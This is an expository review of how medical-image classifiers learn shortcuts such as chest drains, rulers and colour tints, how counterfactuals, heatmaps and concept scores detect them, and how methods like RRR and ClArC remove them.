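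The most common difference the dermatologists recorded was a darker lesion, which they noted in most of the pairs. Like doctors, the classifiers generally used dark pigment as a warning sign. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type its training data did not include.

Other differences had little to do with the lesion, including hair, brown spots, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image. The same feature could have opposite effects in different classifiers. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, which is hard to explain if the tint is a real sign of melanoma.

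Scanoma's outputs matched the dermatologists' answers most closely on both collections, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma, so agreement with the dermatologists was not a guide to accuracy.

### Changing only the colour

A counterfactual often changes several features at once, so the dermatologists' list could include some that had no effect on the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested the pink tint separately. They shifted all 20,260 dermatoscope images towards different tints, using a standard colour formula instead of a GAN, and ran the classifiers again.

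The predictions moved in the directions expected from the counterfactuals. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes are strong evidence that colour affected the classifiers, because the formula did not alter the lesion's shape or texture.

The test also showed that how often a feature changes is a poor measure of how much it matters. The dermatologists recorded a difference in pinkness most often for the competition-style classifier, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm was the most sensitive to the colour shift. The frequencies also depended on how strongly the researchers made the GAN preserve the original image. They reduced the weight on preservation from the usual 100 to 3 so that people could see the changes.

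Most of the other features were not tested separately, because no reliable method could change only an irregular pigment pattern, for example. Darker background skin was particularly hard to interpret. It was common in the "malignant" versions, especially for the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The GANs may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the images cannot show which one the classifier used. Relying on either could harm patients with dark skin, but the remedies would differ.

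The audit also depended on what two people could notice and describe. They could both have missed a faint pattern that strongly affected a classifier.

### Removing a pacemaker or adding a drain

Researchers can also test a suspected shortcut directly by using the counterfactual generator to edit the artefact instead of the diagnosis. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion method called FastDiME.

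The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise the artefact, such as a pacemaker, and used it to guide FastDiME's edits. FastDiME also builds a mask around the area it is changing and restores the rest of the image. The researchers then gave the edited images to a separate diagnostic model. A developer can run this test on new images without knowing the patients' diagnoses.

To check the method against known shortcuts, the researchers trained three diagnostic models for each of three tasks, using data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the disease contained the artefact. The 50% set was balanced. They measured each model's AUROC on test images with the same mix as its training data and on a balanced test set. They used FastDiME to remove the artefact from balanced test images that had it and add it to those that did not. The last two columns show the average effect of these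 edits on the model's confidence in the disease.

| Disease and artefact | Diseased training images with artefact | AUROC, same mix / balanced | Average size of change, either direction | Fall after removal | Rise after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
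| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 / 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The edits most affected the models with the strongest shortcuts, as they should. This is direct evidence that the method can confirm a suspected shortcut, at least a strong one.

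Weaker shortcuts are harder to distinguish from the side effects of editing. Removing the pacemaker changed confidence by an average of 0.15, regardless of direction, in the 75% model and by 0.12 in the balanced model, for which the pacemaker was not a useful clue. A hospital that measured 0.12 on its own model could not tell from that figure alone whether the model relied on a shortcut. The direction of the change is more informative here. Removing the pacemaker lowered average confidence by 0.14 in the 75% model but barely changed it in the balanced model, where increases and decreases cancelled out.

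Adding an artefact can also reveal a shortcut that removing one misses. In the most biased model, removing the drain lowered confidence by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22. Removal may have had less effect because FastDiME left parts of the drain behind. In a separate check of the edits, average confidence that the artefact was present changed by 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. A developer who tested only by removing drains could have approved a model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains no longer predicted the disease.

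FastDiME is also practical to run. It took 46 minutes on 1,000 photographs of faces, compared with just over 12 hours for DiME, the method it is based on.

### When removing the drain also heals the lung

An image generator learns from data, so it can learn the same spurious correlations as the model under test. In the invented hospital described earlier, 490 of the 500 X-rays without a drain also showed no collapsed lung. A generator trained on this hospital's X-rays might remove the air around the lung whenever it removes a drain. A model that used only the lung would then correctly change its answer, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the drain.

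To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the classifier that guides the edits only on images of patients with the disease, so that it could not use signs of disease to recognise the artefact. But the invented hospital has only ten X-rays of a collapsed lung without a drain, so this precaution would be hard to apply where the shortcut is strongest. The mask is also less useful for drains, which often run through the area where the air collects.

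One check is to show a radiologist the original and edited X-rays in random order and ask whether each shows a collapsed lung. If the edits change the radiologist's answers, they have altered signs of collapse as well as the drain. Another check is to run the images through the generator without asking for any change. Any resulting change in the model's predictions is a baseline for judging the effect of removing the drain.

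Retraining the generator is a weaker check, because a second generator trained on the same images could learn the same bias. DeGrave and colleagues retrained theirs and found that the same features changed, which suggests that the result was not due to chance in one training run.

### Differences that the model never used

A counterfactual can also show how two sets of images differ without showing what the model relies on. DeGrave (2024) explains in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that a CycleGAN, a type of GAN, learns to turn images from one set into images that could belong to another, without using any particular classifier. It might turn X-rays of patients without COVID-19 into ones that look like those of infected patients. If the two groups came from different hospitals, the altered X-rays might have a different text marker, even if the diagnostic model ignores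 text.

This limits what the image-translation part of the 2021 COVID-19 audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee can show by itself. Translated images can suggest possible shortcuts, including ones nobody has listed. To find out whether a model uses one of them, a developer has to change that feature alone and run the model again. For example, if a translated X-ray has a new marker and a darker border, the developer can restore only the original marker, then only the original border, and compare the predictions.

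Methods that do use the classifier can also alter features that it ignores. DeGrave and colleagues adapted a GAN method for skin images. In the original method, the discriminator compared each altered image with real images that the classifier had given the target prediction. This encouraged the generator to copy everything typical of those images, including features that the classifier ignored. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare altered images with all real images, so that only the classifier's score rewarded a move towards "benign" or "malignant".

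### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid the generator's biases by not using one. To change a "healthy" prediction to "diseased", their method follows these steps:

1. Find the most similar image that the model labels diseased.
2. Find a minimal set of pixels in that image that is enough for the model to label it diseased when all the other pixels are covered.
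3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy image, and move its pixel values gradually towards the values in that set.
4. If the prediction does not change, try a larger rectangle.
5. When the prediction changes, smooth the edges of the altered area.

The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that the models had labelled negative. They report that its counterfactual images changed the models' predictions while staying closer to the originals than images from methods that use generators.

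They also dispute that counterfactual images need to be realistic. In their view, if a small change that does not look like disease makes a model diagnose disease, an audit should expose that fault. This is reasonable for testing how easily a model makes mistakes, but the altered patch may resemble an adversarial example more than anything a hospital would encounter. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) argues instead that a plausible image is easier to understand because people can compare it with the original scan.

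A counterfactual image that stays close to the original also does not prove that the method has found the feature the model usually relies on. Because the method changes one small area at a time, it is poorly suited to finding shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as the pink tint in the dermatology audit.

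## Do explanations expose a shortcut nobody suspected?

Most tests of explanation methods begin with a shortcut the researchers already know about. Pahde and colleagues, for example, knew which artefacts their searches should find. To test whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, researchers have to give people a faulty model without telling them what is wrong with it, and see whether the explanations lead them to the fault.

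### A hospital tag on children's hand X-rays

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a model's fault to an engineer who didn't know about it. In their hypothetical example, she receives a model for detecting knee arthritis that relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

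The experiments used three sets of images: 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which the models sorted into five stages of growth; 5,778 knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each experiment added one signal to the images in one class, either a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

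They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They took signal-free images that the model did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and calculated the share that the model then assigned to that class. A model counted as faulty if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. Models in between belonged to neither group, so the study covers only very strong shortcuts. Weaker ones, which are common in real models, are probably harder to detect.

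Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and two images of random noise score close to 0. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- The known-signal measure compares a faulty model's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
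- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of faulty and normal models on images without the signal. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's heatmaps look normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the heatmaps of faulty and normal models on images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal model looks faulty. A second version compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

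These are the results for the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.

| Images | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | False alarm, against ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
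| Knees | Known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | False alarm, against ideal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | False alarm, against ideal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

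All four methods highlighted the tag at least moderately well when it was in the image. A developer who already suspects a tag can therefore get some confirmation from a heatmap, but only by choosing an image that contains the tag and generating the heatmap for the class the tag predicts.

The blur was much harder to find. Known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, so even a developer who suspected the blur would have learned little. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

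### What if the engineer never sees the tag?

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps do not reveal a signal the user doesn't know about. The cause-for-concern values support this for guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps looked much alike for faulty and normal models. For the other three methods, the values were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the faulty models' heatmaps differed from the normal ones even on images with no tag.

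That difference may not have come from the shortcut, because two normal models that start training from different random weights can also produce different heatmaps. The study gives no figure for how much they differ. The engineer also has no normal model for comparison, so she would notice only heatmaps that look wrong on their own.

In another way the measure is too pessimistic, because it assumes that she never looks at an image with the tag. Suppose an artefact appears in 2% of a hospital's images and she inspects 50 heatmaps chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the images contains it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Seeing such an image would help only if she could tell a real warning from a false alarm.

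### False alarms

The study's most damaging finding for heatmaps is that they often highlighted the tag even for normal models, which did not use it. On dog photographs, gradient heatmaps matched the ideal heatmap for a tag shortcut slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.48 for normal models and 0.49 for faulty ones. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.46 for normal models and 0.67 for faulty ones.

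This agrees with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. A highlighted tag is at most a reason to test the model further.

Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to measure how strongly a model's prediction of each growth stage depended on the planted signals and on the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they tested specifically for the tag or the stripes, the scores of faulty models differed significantly from those of normal models, and the normal models' scores did not indicate a shortcut.

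But somebody has to think of the tag first. When the researchers compared only the scores for parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models. An engineer who tested only sensible medical concepts would therefore probably have seen nothing wrong. The scores may still have differed, since a comparison of a few concepts could easily miss a small difference.

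A method called ACE is meant to avoid this problem by cutting images into segments and treating each one as a possible concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The study also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected the model's error on a given test image. When a faulty model was tested on an image with the planted signal, the most influential training images tended to have the signal too. An engineer could notice this, but only if she picked a test image with the signal.

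A common way to judge these rankings could have misled her. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images share the test image's class, and a high count is supposed to show that the model learned sensible similarities. But the count went up in faulty models. One likely reason is that every tagged training image belonged to the same class, so a model that matched images by their tags would also match them by class.

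### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models for themselves. The participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

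| What participants saw | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: faulty model | Informed: normal model | Informed: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No uninformed group clearly rejected the faulty model. Among the informed groups, only the one with concept scores did. The researchers concluded that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know what to look for.

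The ratings are a little more encouraging. Uninformed people who saw any kind of explanation gave the faulty model a median of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it 4, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. People shown influential training images also gave the normal model a median one point lower, so this method may only have made them more cautious. Heatmaps and concept scores did not lower the normal model's median rating, so they may have helped people tell the two models apart.

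Even so, a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that is neutral about a faulty model might still buy it. A lower rating also doesn't show that anyone had identified the planted signal.

With heatmaps, people who knew about possible spurious signals also rated the faulty model no lower than people who didn't, even though heatmaps should have been most useful to those who knew. Concept scores may have worked better because they attach a number to a named feature, whereas someone reading a heatmap has to decide what a bright patch means.

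It is unclear how well these results apply to medicine. Only about half of the 200 participants had ever trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning, so a professional auditor might do better. But anyone can see that a tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, while an auditor may have to ask a doctor whether a highlighted feature on an X-ray matters.

### Information that people cannot see

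*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) challenged the conclusion that explanations are ineffective. It argued that the three measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across kinds of explanation, because each kind needs its own measure of similarity.

A demonstration of the problem used artificial heatmaps for a simple task. The ideal heatmaps highlighted a planted stripe for a faulty model and the correct shape for a normal one, so the two sets should have differed clearly. These heatmaps had a cause-for-concern score of 0.991, while heatmaps of pure noise, which contained no information about the model, scored 0.996.

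These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who found that pairs of random images had an SSIM close to zero. The two teams may have scaled their heatmaps differently, which can change SSIM a great deal. Whatever the reason, an SSIM range such as 0.2 to 0.4 may not indicate the same degree of similarity in every study.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a test in which a program takes the place of the person looking at the explanations:

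1. For each planted signal, train 100 faulty models and 100 clean ones, starting from different random weights.
2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty.
3. Test this classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

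The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier sees equal numbers of explanations from faulty and clean models, and learns to use them as well as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if faulty and clean models produce the same explanations with the same frequencies, and 1 if no explanation could have come from both. Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy because their classifiers were usually not good enough for the formula to hold.

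They tested three kinds of explanation on two collections of computer-drawn shapes. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients.

| Images | Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Small square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| | Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Small square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
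| | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| | Noise over the whole image | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The most surprising results came from images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it. On 3dshapes, the classifier could still identify a faulty model from the heatmaps of these images at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in them that would let a person do the same. On dSprites, its accuracy for these images was only 59% to 69%.

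So the heatmaps contained information about the fault, but not in a form that people could use. This fits the earlier finding that faulty and normal models had different heatmaps even when no tag was present. Adebayo and colleagues' practical conclusion still largely holds, because an engineer has to be able to see the difference or have a tool that detects it.

Building such a tool would be difficult. Each classifier learned from models with the same planted signal it later had to detect, so its builder must already know which shortcut to plant. The published results don't show whether a classifier trained on models that rely on stripes could recognise one that relies on chest drains. The shapes are also far simpler than medical images, and few hospitals could train 200 models to check one.

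The test used equal numbers of faulty and clean models, so it understates the share of alarms that would be false if most models were clean. Suppose that 10 of 100 medical models have a serious shortcut, and that a tool correctly classifies 80% of faulty models and 80% of clean ones. It will catch 8 of the 10 faulty models and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 clean ones, so more than two-thirds of its 26 alarms will be false.

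### Do other methods find planted shortcuts?

The four heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested all depend on gradients, so other methods might do better. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) compared a wider range on models that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert. The researchers added an artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with the condition. The artefact was either a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted edge that hid part of the bottom of the image.

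The test images had the same mix of artefacts as the training images, so the models seemed to improve as the shortcut became more common. Their AUROC came close to 1 when every diseased X-ray had the artefact.

Sun and colleagues applied guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation to an ordinary network. LIME and SHAP estimate how different parts of the image affect the output, and Gifsplanation makes counterfactual images. The researchers also tested Attri-Net, a model designed to be interpretable. It produces a map of the evidence for each disease, then applies logistic regression to those maps to make its prediction.

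The main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. This share should be close to zero for a model that does not use the artefact and rise as the model relies on it more. A second measure checked whether the explanation changed when the artefact appeared or disappeared.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP detected the tag very well but the bright lines poorly, perhaps because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside one patch. In the examples shown, only Attri-Net made the lines easy for a person to see. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model used the artefact. In the 2022 study, it matched the tag most closely of the four methods but also gave the most false alarms. Both studies therefore suggest that it highlights conspicuous objects regardless of what the model has learned.

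The first measure limits the score possible for large artefacts. If an artefact covers 20% of an image, at most half of it can be among the top 10% of pixels, so a perfect explanation would score only 0.5. This limit may partly explain the differences in score between the tag and the larger artefacts.

Sun and colleagues concluded that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify a model that relies on a spurious signal, but their experiment supports this only when the shortcut is already suspected. Calculating the score requires knowing where the artefact is. They also used only images on which adding or removing the artefact changed the prediction, and a developer who can make that comparison has already found the shortcut. Nobody had to work out from the explanations what was wrong, although Sun and colleagues described experiments with people as the ultimate test.

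The study is still some of the better evidence for readable models, because Attri-Net gave the most consistent results. It is only one such model, though. The researchers considered another, CoDA-Nets, but left it out because it needed lengthy tuning for each experiment.

Searching real data is less convenient than planting artefacts, but it is closer to what an auditor does. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining*, a radiologist with twelve years' experience listed confounders using artificial X-rays generated as explanations. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays from the training data and found the same confounders in a large proportion of them.

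This shows that an expert can use generated images to learn what a dataset contains, even when nobody has planted a feature for the expert to find. It is weaker evidence that the images can expose an unsuspected shortcut, because finding a catheter in many X-rays doesn't show that the model relies on it, and radiologists already had reason to suspect catheters. Nobody had a complete list of confounders, so the study also can't show how many the radiologist missed.

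### Doctors with a biased model

Besides developers and auditors, doctors might notice a shortcut while using a model. Some regulators hoped they would if the model explained its predictions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

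Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

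The biased models were extreme. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice something was wrong.

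Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models made clinicians' diagnoses considerably less accurate, and the heatmaps did not prevent this. Without heatmaps, most of the drop in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

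The heatmaps reduced the loss in accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have prevented more than half of the loss. Clinicians were still much less accurate with a biased model and a heatmap than with no model.

This is the strongest evidence on how clinicians respond to a shortcut, because the study was large and randomised and used real X-rays. Still, the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients, not audit a model, and each saw only three biased predictions. They took part online and were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Specialists who interpret images for a living might have understood the heatmaps better.

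Heatmaps may add little to doctors' accuracy even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

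The same review reports that 97 surveyed clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and ease of understanding. In another study, 118 people without medical expertise trusted counterfactual images more than LIME or LRP heatmaps. Such ratings are weak evidence of safety. A good explanation of a faulty model ought to lower people's trust in that model, so a method that raises trust in every model could make shortcuts harder to notice.

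### Auditing a model or explaining one prediction

Two years before Jabbour and colleagues published their results, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against relying on explanations at the bedside. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they accepted that explanations could help people develop and audit a model as a whole, but they did not think doctors could use current methods to decide whether to trust a prediction about one patient.

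Ghassemi and colleagues argued that a heatmap shows only a location, so a doctor who sees a highlighted lung may wrongly assume that the model has recognised pneumonia. The explanation can also be wrong, and the doctor has no way of checking. They pointed out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding the mechanism, because trials have shown that the drugs work. For the same reason, they recommended testing AI models thoroughly and warned against making explanations a condition for clinical use.

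Sandeep Reddy replied in the same journal in 2022 that explainability is important if doctors and patients are to trust medical AI. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't answer the objection that an explanation can lead people to trust a faulty model. The results from Jabbour and colleagues strengthen that objection, since clinicians followed biased predictions even when the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the body.

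Another answer is to use readable models, which worked well in the asthma case. But people can still miss mistakes in a model they can read. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to find errors in a simple house-price model, even though they could see the weight it gave each feature.

The evidence is also mixed for the other half of Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, that explanations are useful for audits. Auditors do have advantages over doctors, because they can compare thousands of images, spend weeks on the work and test a suspicion by experiment. If a heatmap highlights a tag, an auditor can erase the tag from a hundred X-rays and run the model again, so a false alarm takes up some time but need not affect a patient. A doctor who sees the same heatmap has to decide straight away whether to ignore the prediction, and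 ignoring a correct one could harm the patient.

These advantages help most once an auditor has something to test. In the 2022 user study, people who began with no suspicion became slightly more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. An auditor in the same position would do better to run further tests on even a vague doubt than to wait for an explanation that makes the fault obvious.

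## Can a shortcut be removed once it is found?

Once an auditor has shown that a model relies on a chest drain or a ruler, a developer can change the training images, retrain the model with a penalty for using the shortcut, or edit the model's internal activations. Each of these corrections needs information that ordinary medical datasets lack, such as which images contain a drain or where it lies. The methods differ largely in what information people must supply.

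### Changing the training images

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to delete the images that contain it, or edit the shortcut out of those images, and retrain the model. Pahde and colleagues point out that this requires the whole training set, can be expensive and may throw away useful information. In the invented hospital described earlier, deleting every X-ray with a drain would leave 490 patients without a collapsed lung and only 10 with one. Keeping equal numbers in all four groups would leave 40 of the 1,000 X-rays.

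Editing the images keeps more of the data. A developer could use an image generator to erase drains from some X-rays and add them to others, but the generator's mistakes would become part of the training data. If the generator also makes the lung look healthy whenever it removes a drain, the model will train on healthy-looking lungs labelled "collapsed".

### Penalising a marked region

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a method from 2017, leaves the images alone and changes what training rewards. Someone outlines the artefact in each image, which gives a mask m with the value 1 on the artefact's pixels and 0 everywhere else. The training loss then becomes

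loss = classification loss + λ × Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂ log f(x)/∂xᵢ)²

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for image x, and the gradient measures how much a slight change in pixel i would alter the prediction. The added term is large only if the prediction is sensitive to the marked pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Outlining a ruler takes longer than noting its presence, and nobody can outline a change in brightness. If a drain crosses the edge of the lung, the penalty also applies to the valid evidence underneath the drain.

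### Taking a direction out of the activations

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use a concept vector instead of a mask. The developer only needs to know which images in a representative sample contain the artefact, and the artefact doesn't have to be confined to a particular part of the image.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) edits the activations of one layer every time the model runs:

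a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here a is the list of activations for an image, v is the concept vector scaled to a length of 1, and z is the average of the activations for images without the artefact. The product v · a measures how far the image's activations lie along the artefact's direction. The formula replaces this value with the average for images without the artefact and leaves the part of the activations at right angles to v unchanged.

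Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). A skin photograph with a ruler produces the activations (2, 1), and the reference z has a component of 0.5 along v.

1. The photograph's component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
2. That is 1.5 more than the reference.
3. Subtracting 1.5 × v gives (2 − 0.9, 1 − 1.2) = (1.1, −0.2).

The component along v is now 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.5, as intended. But if the first neuron carries evidence about the lesion, that evidence has fallen from 2 to 1.1. This collateral damage happens because the ruler's direction overlaps with the lesion's. If v had been (0, 1), the result would have been (2, 0.5), with the lesion evidence intact.

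P-ClArC edits every image, so it also degrades photographs without a ruler. For example, if a suspicious mole has activations (2, 0) and a harmless one has (0, 0), the projection moves them to (1.58, −0.56) and (0.3, 0.4). Their difference in lesion evidence, the first coordinate, shrinks from 2 to 1.28.

A reactive version, rP-ClArC, edits only images that meet a condition, such as the concept vector detecting a ruler. The two clean photographs would stay unchanged. The photograph with the ruler would still lose almost half its lesion evidence, so the remaining damage would affect only patients whose images contain the artefact.

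### Penalising sensitivity to the artefact

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) applies the idea behind RRR to the concept vector. It retrains the model with the loss

loss = classification loss + λ × (∇ₐ f̃(a) · v)²

where f̃ is the part of the model that comes after the chosen layer. The expression in brackets is the rate at which the diagnosis score changes as the activations move along v. A model that ignores the ruler's direction pays no penalty. The developer can also apply the penalty to one diagnosis only, which helps if the same feature is a shortcut for one label and valid evidence for another.

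The two-neuron example shows why retraining can help. Suppose the later layers add the two activations to get the score. Moving one unit along v, towards "ruler", raises the score by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. After the projection, one extra unit of lesion evidence reaches the later layers as (0.64, −0.48), which raises the score by 0.16 instead of 1.

RR-ClArC could instead produce the weights 1 and −0.75. A unit along v then changes the score by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while a unit of lesion evidence still changes it by 1. With these weights, a unit of lesion evidence would also change the score by 1 after the projection, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Retraining the later layers after a projection can therefore recover some of what it removed. Delzer and Bender explain that the earlier layers have to stay fixed, because retraining them may shift the artefact's direction away from v.

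### Counterfactual images as new training data

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses the altered images from the previous sections to fill in the rare groups:

1. Generate counterfactual images that change the biased model's diagnosis.
2. Ask a teacher, ideally a medical expert, whether the true diagnosis has changed.
3. If it hasn't, keep the altered image and give it the original label. Discard the rest.
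4. Add the kept images to the training set and retrain.

For example, suppose healthy tissue slides mostly come from a hospital whose images are pink, and cancerous ones from a hospital whose images are purple. A counterfactual might turn a healthy pink slide purple, and the model would then diagnose cancer. A pathologist would see that the tissue is still healthy, so the slide can be added to the training set as a healthy purple example, of which it had few.

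The teacher doesn't have to know about the shortcut in advance, so CFKD needs no group labels. It can also work when a group has no images, according to earlier experiments that Delzer and Bender describe, whereas the other methods they tested cannot.

The expert's workload is still large. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals per image for datasets of 1,000 images, so an expert could have to judge up to 4,000 altered images per dataset. Marking the shortcut in the original images would take 1,000 judgements, but the expert would already have to know about the shortcut.

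### Two methods that do without explanations

Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) trains the model to reduce its loss on the group with the highest loss, instead of its average loss. In practice, it updates the model on all the groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses. It can also add a term C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant. If a rare group has 8 images and a common one has 392, the rare group's extra term is seven times as large.

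But a large network can memorise eight images, which brings the rare group's training loss close to zero even though the model fails on new cases. Group DRO therefore needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights.

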